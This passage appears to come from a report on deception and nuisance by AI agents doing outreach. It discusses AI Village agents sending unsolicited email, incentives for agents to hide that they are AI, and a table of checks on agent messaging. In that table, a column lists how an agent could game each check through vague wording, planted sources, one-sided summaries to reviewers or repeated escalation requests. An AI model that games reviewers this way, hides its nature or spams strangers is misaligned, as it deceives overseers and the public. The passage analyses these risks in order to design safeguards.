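Nuisance needs a separate check. Before contacting a stranger, an agent can consider whether the person has any reason to want the message, how the agent got the address and how many similar messages it is sending. Willison argues that a human should always decide whether to take up a stranger's time. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the AI Village, thought the emails had probably wasted little time, but Pike's reaction helped persuade the project to tell its agents not to send unsolicited email. A company that recorded the Pike email as a deceptive tactic would look for a false statement to correct and would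 not address the real problem, that the email was a nuisance.

An agent that labels its messages can also lose part of its audience. In September 2026, the security expert Schneier published an email in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The sender claimed to be an AI agent that always identified itself as one, and complained that websites blocked it just as they would block a bot that hid what it was. Schneier accepted that a person might have written the email. Whoever wrote it, such blocking gives agents a reason to hide what they are, and a company that rewards its agent for replies or sign-ups will strengthen that incentive.

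### Comparing the tests

The evidence is strongest for parts of the claim check and for human approval, although little of it comes from marketing.

| Test or step | What it catches | What it misses | Evidence on its errors | How easily an agent can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker check | Invented customers, hidden ties, and one company posing as many people | Fakes from contractors, and real people reciting scripts | Weak: studies of outsiders trying to spot fakes, none of an agent checking its own campaign | Hard for accounts it runs itself, easy if a contractor keeps the records |
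| Claim check | Unsupported and contradicted statements | Many omissions, and claims that match false records | Moderate: large benchmarks, but few adverts | Fairly easily, with vague wording or a planted source |
| Informed-audience test | Senders and motives that readers don't expect | False claims from an openly identified sender | Weak: studies of how well models predict reactions, none of the full test | Easily, by imagining readers who already know |
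| Escalation | Problems that need a fact or judgement the agent lacks | Deception that the reviewer overlooks or profits from | Moderate: small experiments, mostly with volunteers who had nothing to gain | Fairly easily, with one-sided summaries or repeated requests |
| Whole procedure | Deception that at least one test can detect | Deception based on false facts that every test accepts | None | Depends on who controls the records |
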